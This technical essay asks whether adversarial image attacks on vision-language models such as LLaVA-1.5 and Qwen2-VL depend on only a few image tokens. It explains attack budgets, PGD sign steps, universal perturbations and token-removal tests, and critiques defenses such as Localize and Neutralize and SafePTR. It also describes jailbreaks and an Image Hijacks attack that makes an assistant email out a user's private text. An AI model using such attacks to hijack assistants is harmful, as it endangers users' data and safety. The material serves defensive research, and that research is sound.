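# Are adversarial attacks on multimodal models inherently sparse, or sparse only by construction?

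## How an adversarial image reaches the output of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text, a label or, in robots, an action. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered to make such a model give the output they want. The alteration may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be as obvious as a brightly colored square in one corner. Research on adversarial inputs predates vision-language models. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute (NIST, 2025), two groups independently found in 2013 that gradient-based optimization could produce such inputs for neural networks and simpler models.

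A vision-language model can write any sentence, so an attacker has more outputs to target than with an image classifier, which picks one label from a list. A sentence may even be a command if the model runs in an assistant with access to email or a browser. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) built images meant to make a model copy the user's private text into an instruction to send an email.

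Many adversarial images differ from the original in every pixel, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localize and Neutralize* that such attacks depend on a small subset of the pieces the model divides the picture into. They propose a defense that blanks out those pieces. Attackers cannot easily escape this defense if the concentration comes from how the models work, but they may be able to escape it by building attacks differently if the concentration only reflects how researchers have built them so far.

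### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it has few parts and attack researchers still use it as a target. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) built it from the CLIP vision encoder, a small connecting network and the open language model Vicuna. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street and asks what is written on the sign.

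In LLaVA-1.5, the software first resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, and the encoder then cuts it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this kind of encoder, the vision transformer, gives the number of squares as N = HW/P², where H and W are the height and width of the image and P is the side of a square. Here that is 336²/14² = 576 squares, in 24 rows of 24. Each square holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, three colors each). The encoder multiplies them by a learned matrix to get one vector, then adds another learned vector that marks the square's position. Up to this point, no vector depends on pixels outside its own square.

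That independence ends in the encoder's 24 transformer layers. Each layer contains a self-attention step, in which every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the vectors, and a small network that processes each vector separately. Because self-attention is global, a changed pixel in the top left corner can affect the vector for the bottom right corner after one layer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *Break the Visual Perception* that each encoded vector therefore tends to carry information from related vectors, so that vectors from one object or region cluster together. Each vector keeps its square's place in the grid but no longer represents that square alone.

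The projector, the network that connects the encoder to the language model, then translates the encoder's vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first LLaVA, whose projector was one learned matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. The projector processes each vector separately, so it does no further mixing of information between parts of the image. Its output is 576 image tokens, which are vectors that each represent one small piece of the image and have the same length as the vector for a word.

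The language model receives the image tokens as a prefix, ahead of the user's question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. In the 7-billion-parameter version, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), it has 32 layers of its own, and in these the tokens of the question and of the answer draw on the image tokens. The model writes its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

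p(answer | image, prompt) = ∏ᵢ p(tokenᵢ | image, prompt, answer tokens before i)

Each new token depends on the image, the question and the text the model has already written. An image that changes the first few words of a reply can therefore change the rest through those words.

Wang and colleagues write the path from image to answer as one function, z = F(M(I(x)), q). The encoder I turns the image x into vectors, the projector M translates them, and the language model F combines them with the question q to give the answer z. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use backpropagation to find out whether slightly raising each color value of each pixel would make a desired answer more or less probable. The attacker then produces the adversarial image by repeatedly making small changes that raise this probability.

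LLaVA-NeXT encodes an image as up to 2,880 tokens, in five groups of 576, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), so "a few tokens" means little without the total. Some other models put a resampler between the encoder and the language model. It condenses the encoder's vectors into a smaller set, so an image token in these models does not correspond to a single square of the image.

### Goals, access and success

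The perturbation is the adversarial image minus the original. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) states the attacker's two basic goals as optimization problems. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the output as far as possible from the correct one, so any wrong reading of the street sign counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output in advance, such as a sentence that sends the user to a malicious website, and looks for the perturbation that brings the model's answer as close to it as possible.

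The literature uses two overlapping terms for attacks on language models, prompt injection and jailbreak. Prompt injection overrides the instructions that the developer or user gave the model. The attacker need not be the user. In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the input in a web page or document that the system later takes in. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer tried to prevent, and the attacker is often the user. Zhang and colleagues treat the jailbreak as a special and extreme form of prompt injection. They also separate attacks that put readable text or visible layouts into a picture from attacks that perturb its pixels. Readable text shows where in the picture the attack is, but the location of a pixel perturbation can be unclear.

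Attackers also differ in their access to the model. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and observe outputs but has little or no other information. Gray-box access lies between the two, and it is common with vision-language models because many share a public encoder. Wang and colleagues, for example, compute their perturbations from the encoder alone and then test them on complete models.

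Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. It depends heavily on how success is defined, so equal rates under different definitions do not mean equally strong attacks. Bailey and colleagues counted their fixed-sentence attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. Their email attack had to produce a correctly formed command containing the user's text. For jailbreaks, they judged by hand whether the model had made a reasonable effort to comply.

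### What the attacker may change

Without some limit the attacker could simply replace the picture. Researchers therefore fix a budget, and the budgets differ in shape.

An L∞ attack may change every color value in an image, each by at most a fixed amount ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. According to Bailey and colleagues, the limit is meant to keep the image looking ordinary enough that a person will pass it on to a model.

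An L0 attack may change at most a fixed number of pixels, but it can set each of them to any color. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) allow changes to 4, 9 or 16 pixels. Sixteen pixels are about 0.03% of a 224 × 224 image.

A patch attack changes only one connected region of the image, usually with no limit on color. For example, someone who controls a picture on a website controls one rectangle of the screenshot that a browsing assistant receives. Bailey and colleagues also consider an attacker who does not know where on the screen the rectangle will appear, so they move the patch to a random position for each image during optimization.

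A universal perturbation has to work on many images, many prompts or both. For example, a single image can draw the same reply whatever the user asks. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, a prompt-specific attack maximizes the probability of one target answer t to one prompt x, while a universal attack on prompts maximizes the sum ∑ₖ log P(tᵏ | xᵏ, image) over a set of prompts xᵏ with their targets tᵏ. Universality places no limit on the perturbation's size or shape, so it can be combined with any of the budgets above, as in universal patches and universal L∞ perturbations.

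### Pixel, token and influence sparsity

"Sparse" can describe three properties of an attack. An attack has pixel sparsity if it changes only a few pixels. It has token sparsity if the changed pixels belong to only a few image tokens, which in LLaVA-1.5 means they lie in only a few of the 576 squares. It has influence sparsity if its effect on the output depends on only a few image tokens, however many the attacker changed.

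Pixel and token sparsity are matters of geometry, and for LLaVA-1.5 one can work them out by hand:

| Perturbation of the 336 × 336 image | Pixels changed | Squares touched, of 576 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 scattered pixels | 16 | up to 16 |
| 16 pixels in a row | 16 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 × 4 block | 16 | 1, 2 or 4 |
| L∞ perturbation of the whole image | up to 112,896 | 576 |

About 63% of the possible positions for a 4 × 4 block fall inside a single square, 33% straddle two and 4% cover a corner where four meet. Botocan and colleagues held the number of altered pixels fixed to test whether an attack works better when it disturbs many squares slightly or a few heavily. They changed the image after the model's own preprocessing, which also keeps the pixel count accurate, since resizing a photograph can blend an altered pixel into its neighbors or remove it.

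The image alone does not show whether an attack's influence is sparse. An L∞ perturbation changes all 576 squares, but the attack may depend on only thirty of the resulting tokens, so that restoring the other 546 to their clean values would not weaken it. The opposite is equally conceivable. A patch inside one square can slightly shift hundreds of image tokens through 24 layers of self-attention, and the output may respond to the sum of those shifts. That attack would be sparse in pixels and in tokens but not in influence.

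"Depends" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that an attack needs certain tokens or that those tokens are enough for it. If an attack needed every image token, removing a few would stop it, even though those few could never have carried it alone. Showing that an attack fails without certain tokens therefore doesn't show that it would succeed with only those tokens.

### What "inherent" and "by construction" predict

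Pixel and token sparsity often follow trivially from the attack's constraints. An L0 attack is only allowed to change a few pixels, and a small patch covers only a few squares. The open question is whether influence sparsity is inherent, especially in attacks that could use the whole image. It is inherent if something in the model, such as its architecture or training, forces any successful attack to work through a few tokens. It is by construction if it results from the attack's budget, or from an optimizer that stopped at the first solution it found because nothing in its objective favored a more spread-out one. Experiments can distinguish these explanations by changing one factor and holding the others fixed.

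The first test changes the attacker's constraint from a small patch to an L∞ budget over the whole image. The number of influential tokens should stay low if sparsity is inherent, but grow with the area the attacker may change if the constraint caused it. A low number under L∞ would rule out the constraint as the cause, but the optimizer could still be responsible.

Comparing models helps to show whether the concentration comes from the architecture, the training or the attack method. If it comes from the architecture, it should persist when the model is retrained on different data and change when the encoder mixes information across image positions differently. If it comes from training, it should vary between models that share an architecture. If it comes from the attack method, the same method should produce similar concentration in different models. Finding similar concentration everywhere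 would settle little, because the models resemble one another and so do the attack methods.

The most informative test changes the attack's optimizer and objective. The attacker could add a penalty for relying on a few tokens, or blank out random tokens at each step so that no small group becomes indispensable. If sparsity is inherent, such an attack fails or needs a much larger perturbation. If sparsity comes only from how attacks are constructed, the attack succeeds about as often as before, with its influence spread across many tokens. One success with widely spread influence would refute the claim that attacks on that model must be sparse, whereas a failure may only reflect a poor search. Spreading the influence might also work but require a larger ε or many more steps. Concentration would then be the default result, and the useful measurement would be how much larger ε must be, or how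 many more steps are needed, to avoid it.

All of these comparisons need a baseline from clean images. When a user asks what a street sign says, the correct answer also depends mostly on the few tokens that cover the sign. If answers about clean images depend on as few tokens as answers about adversarial images do, this concentration reflects how the model uses images in general and is not specific to attacks.

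## Testing which image tokens an attack depends on

The direct way to find out which image tokens an attack depends on is to change some of them inside the model and check whether the attack still produces the intended output. A researcher with both the clean and attacked images can run the model on each and copy vectors from one run into the other. Interpretability researchers call this activation patching. Much of the advice on it comes from work on text-only language models, but the same pitfalls arise with image tokens.

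### Removal and keep-only tests

In a removal test, the researcher runs the model on the attacked image and overwrites the vectors of some image tokens just before they enter the language model. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, an average image token, or the clean image's vector at the same position. If the attacker's output disappears, the attack needed at least one of the overwritten tokens, provided the replacements did not themselves disturb the model.

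A keep-only test works from the clean image. The researcher inserts attacked vectors at a small set of positions S and leaves clean vectors everywhere else, so the language model receives

eᵢ = attacked vector of token i if i is in S, clean vector of token i otherwise.

If the attacker's output appears in a keep-only test, the tokens kept in S are enough for the attack to work. When the replacements are clean vectors, a removal test that overwrites 30 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens is also a keep-only test of the other 546. To show that the 30 tokens are enough, the researcher has to keep them and replace the other 546 with clean vectors.

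In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the same two tests for language models and warn that neither result implies the other.

A keep-only test can succeed even if changing only the matching squares of the photograph would not have been enough for the attack. The vectors in S come from the fully attacked image, and the encoder's self-attention has already mixed changes from other squares into them. To test the smaller perturbation, the researcher would have to restore the original pixels outside the chosen squares and encode the image again.

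### Three attacks on 100 tokens

The two tests can disagree widely. Suppose, for example, that an image has 100 tokens. Each attacked token adds some amount to a score, a removed or clean token adds nothing, and the attack succeeds if the score reaches 0.97.

In an even attack, every token adds 0.01, for a total of 1.00. Removing any five tokens leaves 0.95, and the attack fails. Seeing the attack fail after removing five tokens therefore doesn't show that it depended on those five in particular.

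In a five-token attack, five tokens add 0.2 each and the other 95 add nothing. The total is again 1.00, but losing any one of the five leaves 0.8 and stops the attack. Five tokens chosen at random miss all the important ones with probability

(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) × (92/97) × (91/96) ≈ 0.77,

so the attack survives about 77% of random removals of this size.

In a two-token attack where each token adds 1.0, removing either one leaves 1.0, which is still enough for the attack to succeed. A researcher who removed tokens one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although the attack's influence is very sparse.

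| Attack | Survives removal of 5 random tokens | Fewest tokens whose removal stops it | Fewest tokens that carry it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | never | 4 | 97 |
| Five-token | 77% | 1 | 5 |
| Two-token | 99.8% | 2 | 1 |

The number of tokens that can carry the attack alone distinguishes spread influence from sparse influence, and only a keep-only test measures it. The number of tokens whose removal stops the attack is small in every row, whether influence is spread or sparse.

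Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in terms of logic gates. The five-token attack behaves like an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, so removing its tokens one at a time finds all five, while keeping them one at a time finds none. The two-token attack behaves like an OR gate, which needs only one input, so removing tokens one at a time finds neither and keeping them one at a time finds both. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that removal recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, that restoration does the reverse, and that both recover complete sums. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function.

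An attack could contain such backups too, because an optimizer that keeps raising the probability of the attacker's sentence can add more routes after one already works. Finding them by removing tokens requires testing combinations. LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens form 165,600 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

Random removal gives a rough count of the tokens that an attack cannot work without. If m tokens are each necessary and the researcher removes a random share q of all tokens, the attack still works with probability of about (1 − q)ᵐ. When q is 5%, this probability is 77% for five necessary tokens, 36% for twenty and 5% for sixty. An attack that needs sixty particular tokens would therefore nearly always fail, as the even attack does, although sixty is only about a tenth of the tokens in LLaVA-1.5.

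### Ranking tokens by gradient

Researchers cannot try every set of tokens, so they usually rank the tokens first. The backpropagation that guides an attacker's changes to pixels also yields a gradient for each token's vector. Multiplying this gradient by the change that the attack made gives a score:

rᵢ = (attacked vectorᵢ − clean vectorᵢ) · ∇ᵢ log P(attacker's output).

The score estimates how much the log-probability of the attacker's output would fall if the researcher restored token i to its clean value. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form to find the tokens that matter most when a photograph is blurred, noisy or dark.

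A defender, or anyone else without the clean image, can't compute how the attack changed each token and has to rank tokens by gradient length alone. Gradient length measures how sensitive the output is to a token, so a token can rank high even if the attack barely altered it.

Backpropagating through a whole answer is also slow. Using only the answer's first word is faster, but *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of *Localize and Neutralize*, shows that this can fail when the attacker's sentence and the model's honest answer begin with the same word, such as "I". The gradient of that word's log-probability is the gradient of its raw score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all words' scores. When "I" already has a probability near 1, these two terms nearly cancel. The remainder reflects the model's ordinary tendency to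 begin with "I" and reveals almost nothing about the attack.

Their alternative uses h₁, the last-layer vector from which the model predicts its first word. The score of token j is the length of the gradient of h₁'s own length:

sⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ ‖h₁‖ ‖.

Under several assumptions, they prove that this score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full sentence. One assumption is that the gradient of the later words with respect to h₁ points along h₁, which is a strong assumption for vectors with thousands of components. When the first words matched, 24.55% of attacks still succeeded after the tokens with the highest scores were masked, compared with 30.91% when the first-word gradient chose the tokens. When the first words differed, 0.91% succeeded with either method. The surviving attacks may have depended on tokens that the score missed, or on too many tokens for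 a small mask to cover, and the success rate alone does not show which.

Even an exact gradient describes only small changes. The two-token attack's score of 2.0 is so far above the threshold that slightly altering either token doesn't change the outcome. The gradient can therefore be close to zero at both tokens, even though the attack depends entirely on them. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that removal-type methods based on such linear estimates miss OR gates entirely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with actual replacements in π0.5, a model that controls robots, after changes to its text instructions. The estimates were systematically too small, and in a few layers they were near zero where the replacement had a strongly negative effect, although they still matched the broad pattern across layers. Gradients are useful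 for choosing which tokens to test, but they don't replace testing those tokens by actual replacement.

### Controls for the tests

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, provide a good model of a controlled removal test, on clean images without any attacker. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 to name the objects in a photograph or to give an object's bounding box. To exclude answers that the models guessed from the background, they also painted the object out of each photograph and kept only cases where the models then failed to find it. This left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images. They then replaced chosen tokens with an average image token and compared several ways of choosing them. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, removing 8% of the tokens had these effects:

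| Tokens removed (8% of all) | Localization score | Objects named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Random | 35.1% | 56.6% |
| Highest gradient attribution | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| Tokens overlapping the object | 5.9% | 19.4% |

The random row shows that losing 8% of the tokens does little harm in itself. Even removing 48% of the tokens at random left localization at 25.7% and naming at 54.8%. Without this control, we could not tell whether the drop to 5.9% came from the choice of tokens or from masking itself. Gradient attribution found tokens that mattered, but not the most important set of that size. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports the same ordering in an earlier experiment on LLaVA, where removing an object's tokens did more harm than removing similar numbers of high-gradient or random tokens.

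These results also provide part of the clean-image baseline. Without an attack, a correct answer about an object's position depends on roughly 46 of 576 tokens, at least in the sense that it usually fails without them. A researcher should also apply the attack's critical mask to the clean image, in case those positions matter to every output. Register tokens, which have unusually long vectors and may store information about the whole image, are one group that might, but removing them hardly affected either task in the experiments of Schaumlöffel and colleagues.

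The choice of replacement vectors also needs checking. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for a network's internal values and consider an average slightly more principled. They prefer values from a closely related input, because these keep the network closer to its normal operation. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared replacements for masked regions of the image itself and found that a blurred version disturbed the input less than zeros or random noise. For an adversarial image, the best replacement vectors come from the clean original, which is usually available and differs from the attacked image only by the perturbation. If zeros stop an attack but clean vectors at the same positions don't, the attack failed because the zeros disrupted the network, not because the perturbation was removed from those positions.

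The layer at which the researcher intervenes also matters. Bhutani and colleagues restored all image tokens to their clean values at successive layers of the language model. Beyond a certain layer, which differed between models, this recovered less than half as many answers as restoring them at the language model's input. By then the text tokens have already absorbed much of the image information the model will use, so a removal test in a late layer may find no dependence on any image token. The team also checked that each replacement took effect and that restoring every token at the earliest possible point reproduced the clean answer. Without these checks, a programming error could be mistaken for evidence that the tokens don't matter.

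Networks can also compensate for damage. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, when a researcher disables an attention head in a language model, some other heads take over its function, and in one study this made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If something similar happens with image tokens, a removal test will understate the importance of the tokens it removes.

### The sliding-window experiment

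Zhang and colleagues base their claim about sparse attacks on a removal test in Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba. They took the sequence of vectors that the model's image encoder produces for an attacked image and replaced w neighboring vectors with zeros. The language model answered from the altered sequence, and they recorded the attack success rate. They repeated this for each starting position in the sequence and for several values of w.

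The main experiment used a universal image built with Bailey and colleagues' method to make the model produce one specific string. The attack had an L∞ bound of ε = 32. Another experiment used an image with a 100-pixel patch, also meant to produce a specific string, and a third used a universal jailbreak image with ε = 64.

In all three curves, the success rate stayed close to its original level for most positions of the window but fell sharply at a few narrow intervals. Zhang and colleagues call the tokens in these intervals critical and conclude that many of the others are redundant.

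The valleys show that the tokens do not all contribute equally to the attack. If they did, all windows of a given width would have the same effect, and the curve would be flat. The plateaus also provide two of the controls described above. Their windows have the same width and use the same zero vectors as those in the valleys, so neither the number of missing tokens nor the zeros themselves can explain why the attack fails at particular places. This is solid evidence that influence is uneven, and in two of the three images the perturbation could cover the whole picture.

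The width of a valley depends partly on the width of the window, so it is useful to compare several window widths. A window of width w covers a single critical token from w starting positions, so one such token produces a valley w positions wide. A run of c neighboring critical tokens produces a valley of w + c − 1 positions, from which one can recover c.

The plateaus show that the attack still works when any single window is missing, but not that it works when all of them are missing together, so they support a weaker conclusion than redundancy. The two-token attack fails when both of its tokens are missing, but it would still produce an unbroken plateau unless both fell into the same window.

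Zhang and colleagues go further and describe the critical tokens as an independent substructure "capable of maintaining full performance". They are claiming that these tokens are sufficient, but they report no keep-only test to support this. The sliding window can't replace that test, as a variation on the 100-token example shows. If five tokens add 0.06 each and the other 95 add 0.0075 each, the total is 1.0125. The attack still succeeds when five of the ordinary tokens are removed, because 0.975 remains. It fails when any of the five heavier tokens is removed, because at most 0.9525 remains. Every possible removal of five tokens therefore has the same outcome as in the five-token attack. But the heavier tokens alone reach only 0.30, and this attack needs at least 95 of its 100 tokens.

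Wider windows would expose this attack, since removing six ordinary tokens already stops it. The more tokens a window can remove without harming the attack, the less the attack can depend on many small contributions. The strongest evidence would still come from the missing test, which keeps the critical tokens at their attacked values and returns all the others to their clean ones.

The patch image adds little evidence on whether sparsity is inherent, because the attacker could perturb only the patch. Each Qwen2-VL image token covers 28 × 28 pixels, because the model merges each 2 × 2 block of smaller squares. A 100 × 100 pixel patch therefore touches between 16 and 25 tokens, if the software does not resize the picture. We would expect narrow valleys from that constraint. The valleys do suggest that the encoder's self-attention did not spread the patch's effect evenly over the whole image.

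The order of the tokens makes all three curves harder to interpret. The sequence runs through the image row by row, so a short window removes a horizontal strip. A compact square of critical tokens appears as a separate interval for each row, and a short window never removes the whole square. If some rows can compensate for the loss of others, the curve will not show that those rows matter.

The experiment also covers only one model and one image for each kind of attack, and Zhang and colleagues report no matching curves for clean images. They test clean images indirectly, by measuring how much their masking defense harms ordinary answers. On questions about tiny objects in very large photographs, accuracy fell from 67.62% to 61.75%, a drop about as large as the one on a general benchmark. They infer that information about a small object is spread over more tokens than an attack is.

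Measurements by Schaumlöffel and colleagues give a reason to doubt this inference. In InternVL-3.5, removing the 16% of tokens with the highest gradient attribution lowered the share of correctly named objects by 12.3 percentage points. Removing the object's own tokens, between 10% and 13% of the total, lowered it by 50.1 points. A correct answer can therefore depend heavily on a small set of tokens and still survive the removal of those with the highest gradient attribution.

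### Evidence from other models

Zhang and colleagues' defense, which masks 5% of the image tokens, also stopped most attacks on Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.5. This extends the evidence from removing tokens to two more models, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare their masks with random masks of the same size. That comparison would help distinguish sparse attacks from spread-out ones, because the five-token attack would survive 77% of random masks and the even attack would survive none.

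Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafePTR*, independently reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks. They studied LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and DeepSeek-VL2 and report that less than 1% of tokens in the early-middle layers are responsible for unsafe behavior. They first removed the hidden states of whichever input carried the attack, image or text, from a few consecutive layers at a time. Doing this in two to four early-middle layers cut the attack success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%. Because this test removes the whole image or text from those layers, it can identify which layers the attack depends on but not which tokens.

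To find individual tokens, they compared each token's vector with that of a safety instruction, which asks the model to answer safely and to reply "I am sorry" to harmful content. The distance at a given layer is

S = 1 − cos(token vector, safety-instruction vector),

and a token counts as harmful if its distance exceeds a threshold. In LLaVA-1.5, 0.56% of tokens did so on FigStep, a set of 500 images that spell out harmful instructions as text, and 0.62% on MM-SafetyBench, which has 5,040 pairs of images and prompts. The highest shares came from DeepSeek-VL2, at 1.25% and 1.66%.

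"Harmful" here means far from a safety instruction, whereas a critical token in the sliding-window experiment is one whose loss stops the attack. The share of harmful tokens depends on the threshold the researchers chose, and the calculation doesn't measure whether the attack succeeds. In one example, the harmful tokens covered armed figures, smoke, terrain and some unremarkable background. The images also differ in that they contain readable text or pictures from an image generator, so the harmful content is part of what they depict. That content may be sparse only because words and weapons take up limited space, in which case its sparsity would not be evidence about an L∞ perturbation.

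One of their later experiments comes closer to a removal test by deleting varying numbers of the tokens farthest from the safety instruction. In LLaVA-1.5, deleting 2.5% of tokens lowered the attack success rate only from 51.0% to 39.4% on FigStep and from 52.3% to 43.6% on MM-SafetyBench. Deleting 5% lowered the rates to 4.2% and 3.3%. Since the most distant tokens are deleted first, the 2.5% should in most cases include all of the roughly 0.6% above the threshold for counting as harmful. Most of the attacks that had succeeded still did, so most of these jailbreaks do not need the tokens above the threshold.

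The sharp drop between 2.5% and 5% suggests that the jailbreaks depend on a fairly small set of image tokens. The size of this set is uncertain because Chen, Lyu and colleagues also delete tokens from the user's text and put deleted tokens back in later layers.

*Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) includes a random control for the same kind of jailbreak. Token pruning discards image tokens to make a model faster. With 75% of them discarded at random, jailbreaks still succeeded 52.73% of the time, on average over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and a third collection, JailBreakV. If every attack had needed one particular image token, random pruning would have kept that token only a quarter of the time, so the success rate could not have exceeded 25%. In many of these jailbreaks, other image tokens or the accompanying text must therefore be able to make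 up for the loss of any one token. Large lettering is an obvious source of redundancy, because a word can remain legible with most of its pieces missing.

Discarding tokens also changes how the model behaves, apart from any effect on the attack. The pruning study treats token removal as a source of new vulnerabilities, while *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) argues that it can make multimodal models more robust. If attack success changes after removal, the reason may therefore be that the model has become more or less likely to refuse.

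The closest thing to a keep-only test is a study of degraded photographs. Bhutani and colleagues chose questions that a model answered correctly from the clean image but wrongly after blur, noise, low light or similar damage. They then ran the model on the damaged image, restoring the highest-ranking tokens to their clean values in steps, from one token up to all of them. In four models with image encoders, restoring 12 to 23 tokens inside the encoder recovered half as many answers as restoring every token. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, that range would be 2% to 4%. They needed four to fifteen times as many tokens when they restored them in random order. For Gemma 4, which has no separate encoder, they needed about 22 ranked tokens or 53 random ones.

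Blur and noise affect the whole image, much as an L∞ attack may, and they were not optimized to act through particular tokens. Even so, a small set of tokens was enough to reverse many of the wrong answers. This makes it more plausible that concentration under L∞ attacks comes from how these models process images in general, rather than from something peculiar to adversarial optimization. The comparison is imperfect because the models chose between only two or four options, so a small effect could be enough to change the answer. An attacker who wants one exact sentence has to control every word.

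## How the attacker's constraint and objective shape the perturbation

An L∞ perturbation may cover the whole image because every pixel helps the attack, or because the attack method moves every pixel whether it helps or not. The mathematics of one small step shows that the method alone is enough to explain this coverage.

### The best small step under each constraint

Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the attacker's output, with one entry for each color value in the image. A small perturbation δ raises the log-probability by about

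g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

and the attacker wants the largest sum that the constraint allows.

An L∞ constraint limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker gains the most by moving every color value the full distance ε in the direction that helps. This gives δ = ε · sign(g), and the gain is ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|.

An L2 constraint limits the sum of the squared changes, and the best perturbation is then proportional to the gradient g. An L1 constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker then changes only the input entry where g has the largest magnitude, because a change of a given size has the most effect there. An L0 constraint limits the number of changed entries to k. If the size of each change is also capped, the attacker changes the k entries where g has the largest magnitude, each by the maximum amount.

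A lemma in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) covers the L∞, L2 and L1 cases with one formula. For an Lp constraint,

δᵢ ∝ sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent q − 1 sets how strongly the perturbation depends on the size of each gradient entry. It is 0 for L∞, so every entry changes by the same amount, and 1 for L2. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound, and in the limit only the entry with the largest gradient changes.

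These solutions are exact only for a linear function. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that for a smooth loss, the L∞ and L2 steps fall short of the true optimum by an amount of order ε², so halving ε cuts the shortfall to roughly a quarter.

Take an image with four color values, the gradient g = (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and a budget of 1:

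| Constraint | Best perturbation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 7.5 |
| L2 | (0.87, −0.43, 0.22, 0.11) | 4.6 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| L0, one value, cap 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| L0, two values, cap 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 6 |
| L0, three values, cap 1 | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 7 |

Only the L∞ and L0 rows allow the same change per value, so only they are directly comparable. Changing one value achieves 53% of the L∞ gain, changing two achieves 80% and changing three achieves 93%. If all four gradient entries had the same size, changing one value would achieve 25% and changing two would achieve 50%. The share achieved by changing k values is the sum of the k largest |gᵢ| divided by the sum of all of them. An attacker therefore loses less by changing only a few values when the gradient is already concentrated in a few entries.

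Real L0 attacks have a much looser cap, since they can set a pixel to any color. In LLaVA-1.5's 336 × 336 image, a 16-pixel attack can move each of 48 color values by up to 255, while an L∞ attack at ε = 8 can move all 338,688 values by up to 8. If the gradient were equally large everywhere, the 16-pixel attack would achieve at most 48 × 255 / (338,688 × 8), or about 0.45%, of the L∞ attack's gain. To match that gain, the gradients at its 16 pixels would have to be about 220 times the average. A change of 255 is far too large for the linear approximation, though, so only measured comparisons of dense and sparse attacks can show how much changing 16 pixels achieves in practice.

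### Projected gradient descent

A single step is rarely enough, because the gradient changes as the image does. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as arguably the most widely used attack that relies on gradients. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established it as a standard. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, set out the procedure for any norm. At each iteration, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, takes the best step of size α under the chosen norm, and then projects the result back to the nearest perturbation within the budget. For L∞ this becomes

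δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε).

With ε = 8 and α = 1, a red value that starts at 120 and always has a positive gradient reaches 128 after eight iterations and stays there. A value whose gradient is also always positive but ten thousand times smaller moves just as far. Each update uses only the gradient's sign, not its size, so the finished perturbation doesn't show which changes mattered.

If the gradient in the four-value example were (4, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001), PGD would still move all four values by the full amount, although the first accounts for 99.9% of the gain. A flat gradient would produce an equally dense perturbation. An L∞ attack that takes sign steps is therefore dense in pixels regardless of the model, unless a pixel's gradient is exactly zero or keeps changing sign.

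The L∞ budget permits a dense perturbation, but the sign step produces it. An attacker could change only one pixel by 8 and stay within an ε = 8 limit. Maini and colleagues note that researchers typically use the same norm for the step as for the budget, which is why L∞ attacks and sign steps almost always appear together.

Many attacks are dense before their first step. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Random Starts* that current attacks on vision-language models typically begin from random noise, which contains no information about the original image or the attacker's goal. When that noise covers the whole image, the starting perturbation already changes every pixel.

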